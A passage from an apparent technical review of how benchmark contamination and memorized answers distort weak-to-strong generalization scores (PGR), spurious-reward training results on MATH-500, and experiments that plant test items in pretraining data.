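With 200 exposed items, the clean ceiling gets 800 items right in total. The student that learned nothing still gets 680, so PGR is 80/200, or 0.40, compared with 0.33 with the contaminated ceiling. Someone who looked only at this comparison might conclude that the contaminated ceiling makes PGR a more conservative estimate.

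The comparison changes as exposure increases. In the following table, the student always has a clean PGR of 0 and perfect recall:

| Exposed share c | Student's accuracy | PGR with a clean ceiling | PGR with a contaminated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.60 | 0.89 |

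With these accuracies, PGR is 2c with the clean ceiling and 2c/(1 + c) with the contaminated one. PGR exceeds 1 with the clean ceiling when more than half of the items are exposed, but with the contaminated ceiling it reaches 1 only when every item is exposed.

A PGR of 1.20 would mean that a model trained on flawed labels had beaten the same model trained on true ones, which looks impossible, or at least strange enough to make a researcher check the data. The shared ceiling lowers the PGR to 0.75, which looks like a good result and removes that warning sign. The PGR is lower because the student now counts as having fully recovered the gap, and no more, on every item that both models remember. At an exposed share of 0.20, even the clean ceiling gives an ordinary value, so there is no warning sign with either ceiling.

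A PGR above 1 is a reason to look for contamination, but not proof of it, and researchers don't always treat it as a problem. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical treatment of weak-to-strong generalization, notes that PGR usually lies between 0 and 1, but some published values are higher. One table in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) gives 11.4% accuracy for the supervisor, 19.6% for the ceiling and 21.8% for a student trained by a two-stage method, which makes a PGR of 1.27. This can happen without leaked answers, since the student's training procedure may simply be better than the ceiling's. The supervisor and ceiling are also only 8.2 points apart, so even a small lead over the ceiling raises PGR well above 1.

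### Flagged items and remembered items

An exposed share of 0.60 is close to one published estimate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, flagged 63% of SiQA as contaminated. SiQA is a set of questions about everyday social situations, and Burns and colleagues included it among their 22 language datasets. Llama 3 and GPT-4 had different pretraining data, so the figure doesn't carry over directly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes base models that have memorized complete benchmark questions and reference answers and can reproduce them when the prompt contains neither.

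The example also assumes that a model recalls every exposed item, which is far from true for SiQA. Meta estimated that contamination had raised its models' SiQA scores by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points. An automatic search flags an item when some of its text overlaps with the training data, but the overlapping text may not include the answer, and the model may not remember what it saw.

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It compares several methods of detecting contamination on 13 benchmarks, using Llama 1 and Pythia models. On SiQA and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, the methods flagged up to about half of the items, but the flagged items had no measurable effect on any model's score. On ten of the other benchmarks, at least one method found a significant effect for some models.

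That work measures the effect as an "estimated performance gain", which is a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean items. We can rewrite PGR with these gains. If d_w, d_s and d_g are the gains of the supervisor, student and ceiling, then:

PGR = [(s − w) + (d_s − d_w)] / [(g − w) + (d_g − d_w)]

In the original example, the supervisor gains nothing, the student gains 0.08 and the ceiling gains 0.04. PGR is (0 + 0.08)/(0.20 + 0.04), which is 0.33 again. The student gains more than the ceiling, even though both recall every answer, because the ceiling could already work out 80% of those answers and the student only 60%.

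Contamination distorts PGR only through differences between the models' gains. If all three models gain the same amount, the gains cancel and measured PGR equals clean PGR. On SiQA the differences may be small. Suppose the supervisor gains 2.0 points, the student and ceiling gain 2.6 each, and training on true labels would put the ceiling ten points above the supervisor on clean items. A student that learned nothing then has a measured PGR of 0.6/10.6, or about 0.06. A calculation that used the flagged share and assumed perfect recall would have given about 0.75.

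Clean items are an imperfect standard because exposed items may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, famous facts appear on many web pages and may also be easy to work out. A difference between clean and exposed PGR can therefore come partly from the questions themselves, and clean PGR may not exactly match what PGR on the whole test would have been if no answers had leaked.

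### False improvement with model size

Memorized answers can also make PGR rise with the size of the student, which would otherwise be one of the most encouraging results in weak-to-strong research. Suppose three students of increasing size all get 60% of clean items right, the same as their supervisor, so none of them has learned anything useful from the weak labels. The ceilings stay at 80% on clean items, and the exposed share is 0.20. The students differ only in memory. From smallest to largest, they get 80%, 90% and 100% of the exposed items right, and each ceiling matches its student on those items.

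The smallest student has a PGR of 0.04/0.20, or 0.20. The next has 0.06/0.22, or 0.27, and the largest has 0.08/0.24, or 0.33. On a graph, it would look as if larger models generalize better from weak supervision, though clean PGR is 0 at every size.

Larger models would normally have higher ceilings on clean items too. If the three ceilings are 80%, 85% and 90% on clean items, more of the gap comes from those items, and the false rise in PGR is smaller, from 0.20 to 0.23 to 0.25.

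Larger models appear to benefit more from leaked answers. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, added translation test items to the pretraining data of models with one billion and eight billion parameters. When the items included both the original sentence and its translation, the larger model's scores rose 2.5 times as much on average as the smaller model's.

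However, memorization doesn't necessarily increase with model size, because it also depends on how often a model sees an answer and how much other text it trains on afterwards. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* found that additional pretraining on fresh text reduced the advantage from leaked answers, and did so more readily in larger models. If larger students lost more of this advantage, the false trend would be downward as student size increased.

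The calculation can't show whether memorization contributed to the upward trend on the language tasks in the 2023 experiments. Plotting clean PGR against model size would help, because if the trend remained on clean items, memorized test answers could not be its direct cause.

### When contamination lowers PGR

The examples so far assume that the student recalls as many memorized answers as the ceiling. Recall can survive training on weak labels, but the student may lose some of it. The ceiling trains on labels that match its memorized answers.

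Suppose the student gets 70% of clean items right, so clean PGR is 0.50, and weak-label training has cut its accuracy on exposed items to 70% as well, removing the whole benefit of memorization. The ceiling still gets every exposed item right. Exposed PGR is (0.70 − 0.60)/(1.00 − 0.60), or 0.25, and measured PGR is two thirds of 0.50 plus one third of 0.25, or 0.42. Contamination makes this student look worse than it is, because the experiment compares it with a ceiling that still benefits from memorized answers.

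Measured PGR is accurate when exposed PGR equals clean PGR, which for this student happens at 80% accuracy on exposed items. Above 80%, measured PGR is too high, and below 80% it is too low.

Ranking methods by PGR is therefore risky even when every method uses the same models and the same test. The method in this example, method A, has a measured PGR of 0.42. Method B teaches the student less but leaves its recall of memorized answers intact. The student gets 64% of clean items right, for a clean PGR of 0.20. Its total is 512 + 200 = 712 items right, so its measured PGR is 112/240, or 0.47. Method B ranks above method A, although method A recovered more than twice as much of the gap on clean items.

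Training on true labels can also damage a model's recall of memorized answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* finetuned heavily contaminated models on correct solutions to other math problems, and the models got worse at predicting the test solutions. Tests on altered problems suggested that they had improved at math overall while forgetting the leaked text. The models were small (at most 344 million parameters) and wrote out whole solutions, which are harder to retain than yes/no answers. But they were finetuned on correct data, as a strong ceiling model is.

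The effect on PGR depends on which model forgets the leaked answers. If the ceiling forgets them and the student doesn't, the ceiling falls back to 80% on exposed items, the same as the clean ceiling. The student with a clean PGR of 0.50 then has a measured PGR of 160/200, or 0.80. If both models forget everything, exposed items are no different from clean ones and measured PGR is correct.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average over datasets. Suppose a student has a clean PGR of 0.50 on each of two datasets. On the first, it answers every exposed item correctly from memory, and measured PGR is 0.67. On the second, the supervisor's mistakes fall mostly on exposed items, and training has taught the student to rely less on memorized answers, so it gets only 60% of the exposed items right and measured PGR is 0.33. The average is still the correct 0.50, even though both measured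 values are wrong.

*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) makes the same point about methods for removing the effects of contamination. Researchers often judge such a method by whether the treated model's average score returns to that of a model that never saw the test. Suppose the treated model's chance of answering correctly is too high by some amount on half the questions and too low by the same amount on the other half. The average gap is then zero, even though the method hasn't restored the right value on any question. The paper proposes measuring the gap on each question before averaging. For PGR, the nearest equivalent is to report clean and exposed items separately for each dataset.

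### When the supervisor remembers too

The examples so far assume that the supervisor has memorized no answers. If it has memorized some, it gets more exposed items right, so recall gives the student a smaller lead over it. In the original example, with a student that learned nothing, raising the supervisor's accuracy on exposed items from 60% to 80% lowers measured PGR from 0.33 to 0.20. If the supervisor gets every exposed item right, those items add nothing to either gap, and measured PGR equals clean PGR.

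More exposure can therefore mean less inflation. We can put accuracies from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) into the formula. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues planted benchmark questions and answers in the pretraining data of models of several sizes, repeating some items more often than others and holding some back. The smallest model, with 124 million parameters, got 42.2% of the held-back items right, and the largest, with 1.6 billion, got 52.1%.

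Suppose the small model is the supervisor and the large one is the ceiling. The student does no better than the supervisor on clean items but as well as the ceiling on exposed ones, and the exposed share is 0.20. The accuracies in the table are measurements by Bordt and colleagues, while the last column is calculated:

| Copies of each exposed item | Small model, exposed items | Large model, exposed items | PGR of a student that learned nothing |
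|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.1% | 67.6% | 0.33 |
| 12 | 56.9% | 82.3% | 0.39 |
| 32 | 80.7% | 91.9% | 0.22 |
| 144 | 96.5% | 95.4% | −0.03 |

At 12 copies, the larger model has memorized much more than the smaller one, and the inflation is greatest. It would be 0.50 if the supervisor had memorized nothing. At 144 copies, both models answer nearly every question correctly, and the inflation is gone. Bordt and colleagues scored these models without finetuning them and did not run a weak-to-strong experiment, so the last column shows only what the models' accuracies would imply if finetuning left them unchanged.

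Unlike the models in the 2023 experiments, EleutherAI's supervisor (Qwen1.5 0.5B) and student (Llama 3 8B) came from different developers and had different pretraining data. Either model's data may include answers that the other's doesn't. The usual definition of a clean item is based on the student's pretraining data, so an item counts as clean even if its answer was in the supervisor's data. Such items raise the supervisor's score and can make even clean PGR misleading.

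In an extreme case, the supervisor outscores the ceiling and PGR becomes meaningless. Suppose the supervisor has memorized 60% of the test and gets 60% of the rest right, for a score of 84%. The ceiling has memorized none of it and scores 80%. A student that scores 76%, worse than both, has a PGR of (0.76 − 0.84)/(0.80 − 0.84), or 2. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid whenever the weak model beats the strong ceiling, whatever the reason.

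Publishing the three accuracies along with PGR would make such cases obvious. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) relies mainly on test accuracy because the differences in PGR between its weak models were not informative.

Researchers who can estimate c can also use the accuracies for a rough check on contamination, even if they can't identify the exposed items. On balanced yes/no questions, a supervisor should get at least about half of the exposed items right, so recall can add at most about c/2 to the student's lead. If 200 of 1,000 items are exposed, recall can add at most about 100 correct answers to that lead. If the student answers 160 more items correctly than its supervisor, at least about 60 of that lead must come from clean questions, whereas a lead of 80 could come entirely from recall.

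## Random rewards on MATH-500: gains without informative supervision

The weak labels in the 2023 experiments were right more often than chance, so a student could have learned something from them even if it also recalled answers. In 2025, researchers working on a different kind of training rewarded language models at random, which gave the models no information about the correct answers. Some of the models still improved greatly on MATH-500, a public math test whose problems had probably been in their pretraining data.

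### Training with random and wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves a model's performance on tasks, such as math, where a program can check the result. The model trains only on its own solutions. It writes several for each problem, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the group's average. If the rewards for four solutions are 1, 1, 0 and 0, GRPO converts them to +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training makes the first two solutions more likely and the last two less likely.

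In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correctness check with progressively worse substitutes. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model already specialized for math. They trained it on one collection of problems and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Before this training, the model got 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems right.

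| Reward | Solutions that receive a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | Those matching a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each solution with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

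Random rewards produced about 74% of the improvement that true rewards did. Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether 70%, 30% or 0.1% of solutions received a random reward, though at different speeds.

Shao and colleagues suggest that incorrect labels can still guide training, because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones and because a solution has to reach a readable final answer before it can match any label. Random rewards provide neither kind of guidance.

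The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, improved little or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. The effect also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard American math competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and true rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which is newer than all the models' training data, rewards other than true rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Memorized answers would produce this difference between editions, but it is weak evidence of memorization because each edition has only 30 problems.

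### Completing problems from their opening words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether Qwen's training data had included the problems. They cut off each problem partway through and let the model continue the text. One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers n > 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, then worked through it and reached the right answer, 7. Given the same opening, Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

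Wu and colleagues measured how often a model restored the missing text exactly and how often its continuation contained the right answer to the original problem. The following results are for models that received the first 60% of each problem:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact text | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, right answer | Llama3.1-8B, exact text | Llama3.1-8B, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
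| AMC | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% | 1.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

When given part of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could restore the rest for over half of the MATH-500 problems but for none of those in the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench that Wu and colleagues used. Even with only the first 40% of the text, it restored 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems. This is very hard to explain unless the model had already seen the text of the questions.

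The evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized the answers is less direct. Once the model has restored a question, it can try to solve it, and it solves 72.2% of MATH-500 problems when given the whole question. The answer column therefore mixes recalled answers with ones the model worked out. Wu and colleagues point out that Qwen's continuations included coherent solutions, which suggests that its pretraining data contained the problems with worked solutions, but a model that is good at math would also write coherent solutions.

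Llama's low answer rate is also a poor standard of comparison. Llama3.1-8B, a base model, got only 1.6% right even with complete problems, so its 2.4% on partial ones is almost no evidence about memorization. The instruction-tuned version got 43.6% right with complete problems and 15.0% with the first 60% of each problem, so some shortened problems can evidently be guessed or still contain enough information to solve. The gap between 15.0% and Qwen's 53.6% is still large, but the difference in exact completion is stronger evidence of exposure.

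### Training on newly generated arithmetic

Evidence of exposure doesn't show that exposure caused the improvement. Wu and colleagues considered another explanation, that Qwen was better at math than Llama and so could benefit from almost any training. If so, they reasoned, random rewards should also help on problems that Qwen could not have seen.

They wrote a program to generate such problems and called the resulting dataset RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions that take between 1 and 20 steps to evaluate. They used the 5-step and 10-step problems for training, with 700 of each length in the training set and 300 of each in the test set.

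The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. Wu and colleagues instead gave partial credit for coming close. If a is the model's answer, b the correct one and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero, the reward is:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/(|b| + ε), 1)

If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 200.4 earns about 0.80 and an answer of 210 earns about 0.48.

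With these rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, so training had done more than make its good attempts more frequent. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains, which faded as the problems grew from 5 steps to 10. When the researchers inverted the rewards, so that better answers earned less, performance quickly collapsed.

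These results do not rule out mathematical strength as the explanation, although Wu and colleagues concluded that they do. RandomCalculation tests long decimal arithmetic and has few of the word problems, geometry and algebra that pretraining may have prepared Qwen for. Habits that help on MATH-500 might therefore be useless on RandomCalculation even if the model had never seen a MATH-500 problem. LiveMathBench is also an imperfect comparison, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves only 7% of its complete problems. The ideal test would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as those in MATH-500.

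### Why a random reward might favor stored answers

Random rewards raise a solution's probability as often as they lower it, so their effects should cancel out. Shao et al. and Wu et al. both attribute the improvement on MATH-500 to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can change the model in one round of training.

Clipping compares the new probability of each token (a word or part of a word) with its old one. The limits are usually 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. Good rewards raise a token's probability and bad rewards lower it, but once the probability has passed either limit, rewards can only push it back toward its old value.

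A token with an old probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Its probability can cross either one, and the corrections in the two directions roughly cancel. A token at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, this token never crosses its upper limit, so it can get the upward correction but never the downward one. Over many random rewards, tokens that were already very likely therefore become more likely on average.

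Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers before any reinforcement learning, while its probabilities for 10-step arithmetic were more spread out. They argue that clipping strengthened memorized answers, which the model did not have for the arithmetic. They also measured the overlap between the model's responses before and after training with random rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.60 for MATH-500 and 0.25 for 10-step arithmetic. The higher overlap on MATH-500 is consistent with recall, although familiar problems might produce stable responses for other reasons.

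Other researchers doubt that clipping is responsible. Shao and colleagues had switched it off in three ways and found no reliable improvement, though some unclipped runs did well by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the training but found that accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, too large for clipping to determine how the model changed.

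The choice of training algorithm seems to matter. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left performance flat under RLOO and REBEL, but could raise or lower it considerably under GRPO and its predecessor PPO. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO still drifted towards the options that were more likely at the start.

This part of the dispute is about what pushes the model towards its most likely outputs. Whether those outputs are memorized answers or good methods is a separate question, and a bias towards likely tokens would strengthen both.

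### Tracing recall to particular layers

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B by studying it before and after Shao and colleagues had trained it on uninformative rewards. They began with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. As training on incorrect labels went on, perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text, prompts included, so the model was getting better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions. In Llama and OLMo, perplexity rose on both the answers and the full text. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

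They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the correct answers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between words, and a feedforward block, which many researchers think of as a store of facts. Copying the feedforward outputs restored far more answers than copying the attention outputs. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.

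Yan and colleagues concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to that signal and carry it to the output. In two further measurements, the model processed supposedly memorized problems most differently from others at layers 18 to 20, and a simple classifier best told the two kinds apart at layer 20.

One problem illustrates the proposed sequence. The model sometimes gave the correct answer, 4, and sometimes gave 3. In a successful attempt, layer 19 produced an early signal and layer 23 then raised the probability of "4". In a failed attempt, layers 23 to 25 still pushed towards "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker and the model answered "3".

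To test whether these layers caused the improvement, Yan and colleagues replaced the feedforward weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model with those of the untrained one. Accuracy on supposedly leaked problems fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath. Resetting layers 21 and 22 instead lowered accuracy by 6 and 10 points, respectively. Neither reset changed accuracy much on other problems from those benchmarks, and accuracy on the LiveMathBench problems they selected for testing stayed at 70%.

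In a more selective test, Yan and colleagues used a classifier at layer 19 to flag prompts that seemed to trigger recall. For flagged prompts only, they weakened the neurons they had linked to recall. Of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, the classifier flagged 79, and the intervention made 19 answers wrong again. The classifier flagged no problems from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, where scores were unchanged. The intervention therefore affected only MATH-500, but 109 of the 128 newly correct answers stayed correct. Yan and colleagues think the shortcut is spread over more of the network than they altered. The model may also not have recalled those 109 answers.

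A bigger weakness is that Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes what the experiment is supposed to show, because a model that had merely learned to present its answers properly would also go from wrong to right. For example, they treat MinervaMath as contaminated because its scores changed so much, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B had restored only 0.4% of its problems in Wu and colleagues' test. Either the model learned MinervaMath answers without memorizing the wording of the questions, or layers 18 to 20 do something broader than recall.

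Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting, because the same problems improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Their explanation is plausible. If training on uninformative rewards can improve the format of answers to new problems, it can do the same on MATH-500, so some of the gain there would be unrelated to memorized answers.

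### Prompts, formats and coding habits

The starting score of 49.4% may have been misleadingly low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official chat template, the standard markup for a conversation, and 72.2% without it. Base models haven't been trained on conversation, and the template evidently interfered with this one. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised the model's score to about 70.8%, slightly below the 72.2% it reached without the template, and true rewards raised it to about 78.5%. If the two sets of measurements are comparable, random rewards added nothing to the model's best score before training with rewards, while true rewards added about 6 points.

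Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make this objection to a number of reinforcement learning results, and argue that a trained model should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original researchers, supports them. It reports that an irrelevant prompt, without any training, raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Scoring can also depend on format. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), which examines how much of RLVR's benefit on other kinds of task comes from answer format, describes a step in Qwen's evaluation code that searches a response for a letter when a multiple-choice answer isn't in the expected form. Without a step like that, a model that chooses the correct option can be marked wrong because of how it formatted the answer.

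Format and recall can both be part of the explanation. The template lowered Qwen's accuracy even more on incomplete problems than on complete ones. With the first 60% of the text, accuracy was 53.6% without the template and 20.2% with it. Part of that drop may come from the model replying to the truncated question instead of completing it. But the template may also have blocked recall, and training with random rewards may have restored it. A formatting problem explains why the first score was low, but not how the model could answer the questions once it was fixed.

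Shao and colleagues explained that ability differently. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for solutions without it. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. On average across the rewards, about 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model had switched from ordinary language to code.

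They tested this by making the model start each solution with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The first model also stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorized final answers could not explain.

Code can't be the whole explanation either. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only solutions without Python, the format reward stopped working, but incorrect labels still brought the full gain on MATH-500. The model's use of code may itself be a sign that it had seen the problems before, since it stopped using code when Shao and colleagues retold a problem with a different story. They suspect that its pretraining data contained many math solutions written with code. Some of those could have been for MATH problems.

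Chen and colleagues proposed that strong models benefit from random rewards whether or not they have memorized the test. Their main example is a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. This shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of contamination on MATH-500. They also found that a smaller Qwen-Math model, possibly contaminated too, did not improve as much. This suggests that exposure to the test isn't enough by itself to produce the gains, but leaves open whether it is necessary.

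The formula in Chen and colleagues' mathematical argument also doesn't identify anything that would push accuracy up. If a model writes G solutions and n of them are correct, true rewards would give the correct solutions a total push of n(G − n)/G, and Chen and colleagues show that random rewards lose that amount on average. With 16 solutions, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Strong models therefore lose less, which helps explain why their scores fluctuate less during training. But the loss is small only because true rewards would have added little, and it is also 1.75 when only 2 solutions are correct.

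Later work has kept the more general idea that random rewards bring out abilities a model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Random tokens have no stored answer, so this training could not have rewarded the recall of particular solutions. If it improves a model, it presumably strengthens a general way of responding to math instructions, which could still include recalling answers when the model is later tested on problems it has seen.

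The dispute was still unsettled in October 2026. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes explanations based on code, contamination and model strength, and notes that the underlying studies used different prompts, models and clipping. It reports agreement that any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model. The version of *Spurious Rewards* published in 2026 recommends random and other uninformative rewards as a routine control. The safest reading is that Qwen was trained on much of MATH-500 and that training with uninformative rewards can raise its score on that benchmark, but the share of the gain due to memorized answers is unknown.

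### What carries over to weak-to-strong training

The main lesson for weak-to-strong experiments is that a model can improve on a test without learning anything from its supervision, because training can make stored answers or existing skills easier to use. Comparing the result with true supervision doesn't remove this problem, just as it doesn't when the strong ceiling is contaminated. Random rewards still appeared to achieve 74% of the gain from true rewards.

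That figure's baseline is the same model before training, so it is not a PGR. None of these experiments had a weaker supervisor or reported PGR. Even the incorrect labels and majority votes came from the model's own earlier answers, so training on them can't show what happens when a student has memorized an answer that its supervisor hasn't.

The completion test suggests that such differences in memory are common. Wu and colleagues also ran it on the newer Qwen3 base models, giving each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem. The 4-billion-parameter model completed 21.8% of the problems exactly, the 8-billion model 32.0%, and the 14-billion model 43.6%. If researchers used the smallest of these to supervise the largest on MATH-500, the student would probably start with more of the test in memory than its supervisor.

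The training process is too different for the random-reward result to carry over directly to weak-to-strong experiments. With rewards, the model writes its own solutions, and even a random reward can only strengthen or weaken what it has already produced. Finetuning on labels pulls the student towards answers it did not produce. In the one-weight model, labels that match stored answers only half the time give recall a weight of zero, so purely random labels would not release any memorized answers. Ordinary finetuning also has no clipping rule. A weak-to-strong experiment with random labels would test whether the result carries over.

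Gains also depend on the form of the answers. A model that writes out a solution can improve by using code, finishing its working or putting the answer in the right place. The two-way classifier in the 2023 language experiments has little room for such gains. This largely rules out one explanation other than memorization for a student's improvement, but a student classifier also needs some informative labels to learn which output means "correct".

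## Answers planted in pretraining: what exposure to an item does

The dispute over MATH-500 has lasted partly because outsiders don't know exactly what data Qwen trained its models on. Researchers who pretrain their own models can avoid that problem by planting test items in the training data. If they choose the planted items at random, a difference in accuracy between planted and unplanted items must come from exposure or chance, not from the planted questions being more famous or easier.

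The planting experiments described here measured how much a model gains from having read an answer, which mostly had to be assumed in the earlier PGR examples. None of these experiments trained a student on weak labels.

### Random planting in the Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of language models on nearly identical text. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web pages, and the other on the same pages with test questions, biographies and book passages inserted as separate documents. The main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each test item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They dropped any test item that the web pages already contained word for word, so the counts should be accurate.

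One of the planted benchmarks, PopQA, consists of factual questions that the model must answer in writing. Two others, HellaSwag and PIQA, test everyday knowledge by giving several possible completions of a text, and the model's choice is the one to which it assigns the highest probability. Both were among the 22 language datasets in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments. The planted documents contained PopQA questions followed by their answers, and HellaSwag and PIQA texts with the right completion filled in.

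A single copy raised accuracy on all three benchmarks in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues graph accuracy by number of copies but don't list the values. Larger models needed fewer copies to memorize an item. Models trained on 500 billion tokens needed more, because the same number of copies made up a smaller share of their training data.

Planting items mostly did not help with other items from the same benchmark. On items with zero copies, the planted models did slightly better than their unplanted partners on PopQA and under some ways of scoring HellaSwag. They showed no other improvement, and they did worse on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to.

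The models' ordinary benchmark scores fit this pattern. According to a note in the paper, the planted PIQA and WinoGrande items came from the training portions of those benchmarks. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 74% on PIQA without planted text and 75% with it, and 59% on WinoGrande either way. These results support the assumption in the calculated PGR examples that recall helps only on exposed items.

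One benchmark, ELLie, did not fit the pattern. It tests whether a model understands sentences that leave words out. Unplanted models got almost none of it right, while planted models got more than half right even on items with zero copies. Wei and colleagues found that many ELLie items share a first sentence and differ only in the question that follows, so the planted models had trained on items very similar to the supposedly unseen ones. Anyone calculating clean PGR would have to watch for the same problem in datasets that ask several questions about one passage.

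### When a stored answer gives the wrong result

Every WinoGrande item has a twin with the opposite answer. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because the ___ was too large," the missing word is "trophy", but changing "large" to "small" makes it "suitcase". Wei and colleagues planted at most one sentence from each pair. Their models did worse on the twins of planted sentences than on sentences from pairs in which neither was planted. A likely reason is that the twin was similar enough to the planted sentence to trigger the memorized answer, despite the changed word. If a weak-to-strong test contained such twins, recall would lower the student's score on them.

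Wei and colleagues planted some WinoGrande items as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions followed by the answer. When they tested items in the other format, accuracy was lower than on unseen items. For items planted as multiple choice and tested as sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies grew.

In a further experiment, models trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, answered the original questions no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that exposure to reworded questions is harmless, because Hubble models trained on this much text score only 24.9% and 28.0% on MMLU anyway, where guessing gives 25%. The models may have been unable to handle the exam's format.

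Paraphrased biographies gave a different result. Wei and colleagues planted biographies of invented people, then asked the 8-billion-parameter model to choose a missing detail with the rest of the biography visible. Its accuracy was 100% after reading exact copies and 89% after reading paraphrases.

### Storing an answer and using it

Magar and Schwartz's distinction between memorization (storing a label) and exploitation (using it after finetuning) helps explain these results. In *Data Contamination* (2022), they planted labeled examples in pretraining data, including some from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews marked positive or negative, and found that a model can memorize a label without exploiting it.

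Each Hubble biography ends with a long random identification code. The models had stored the code and could write it when the prompt gave the whole biography up to the code. When the prompt gave only the person's name, they produced generic statements instead.

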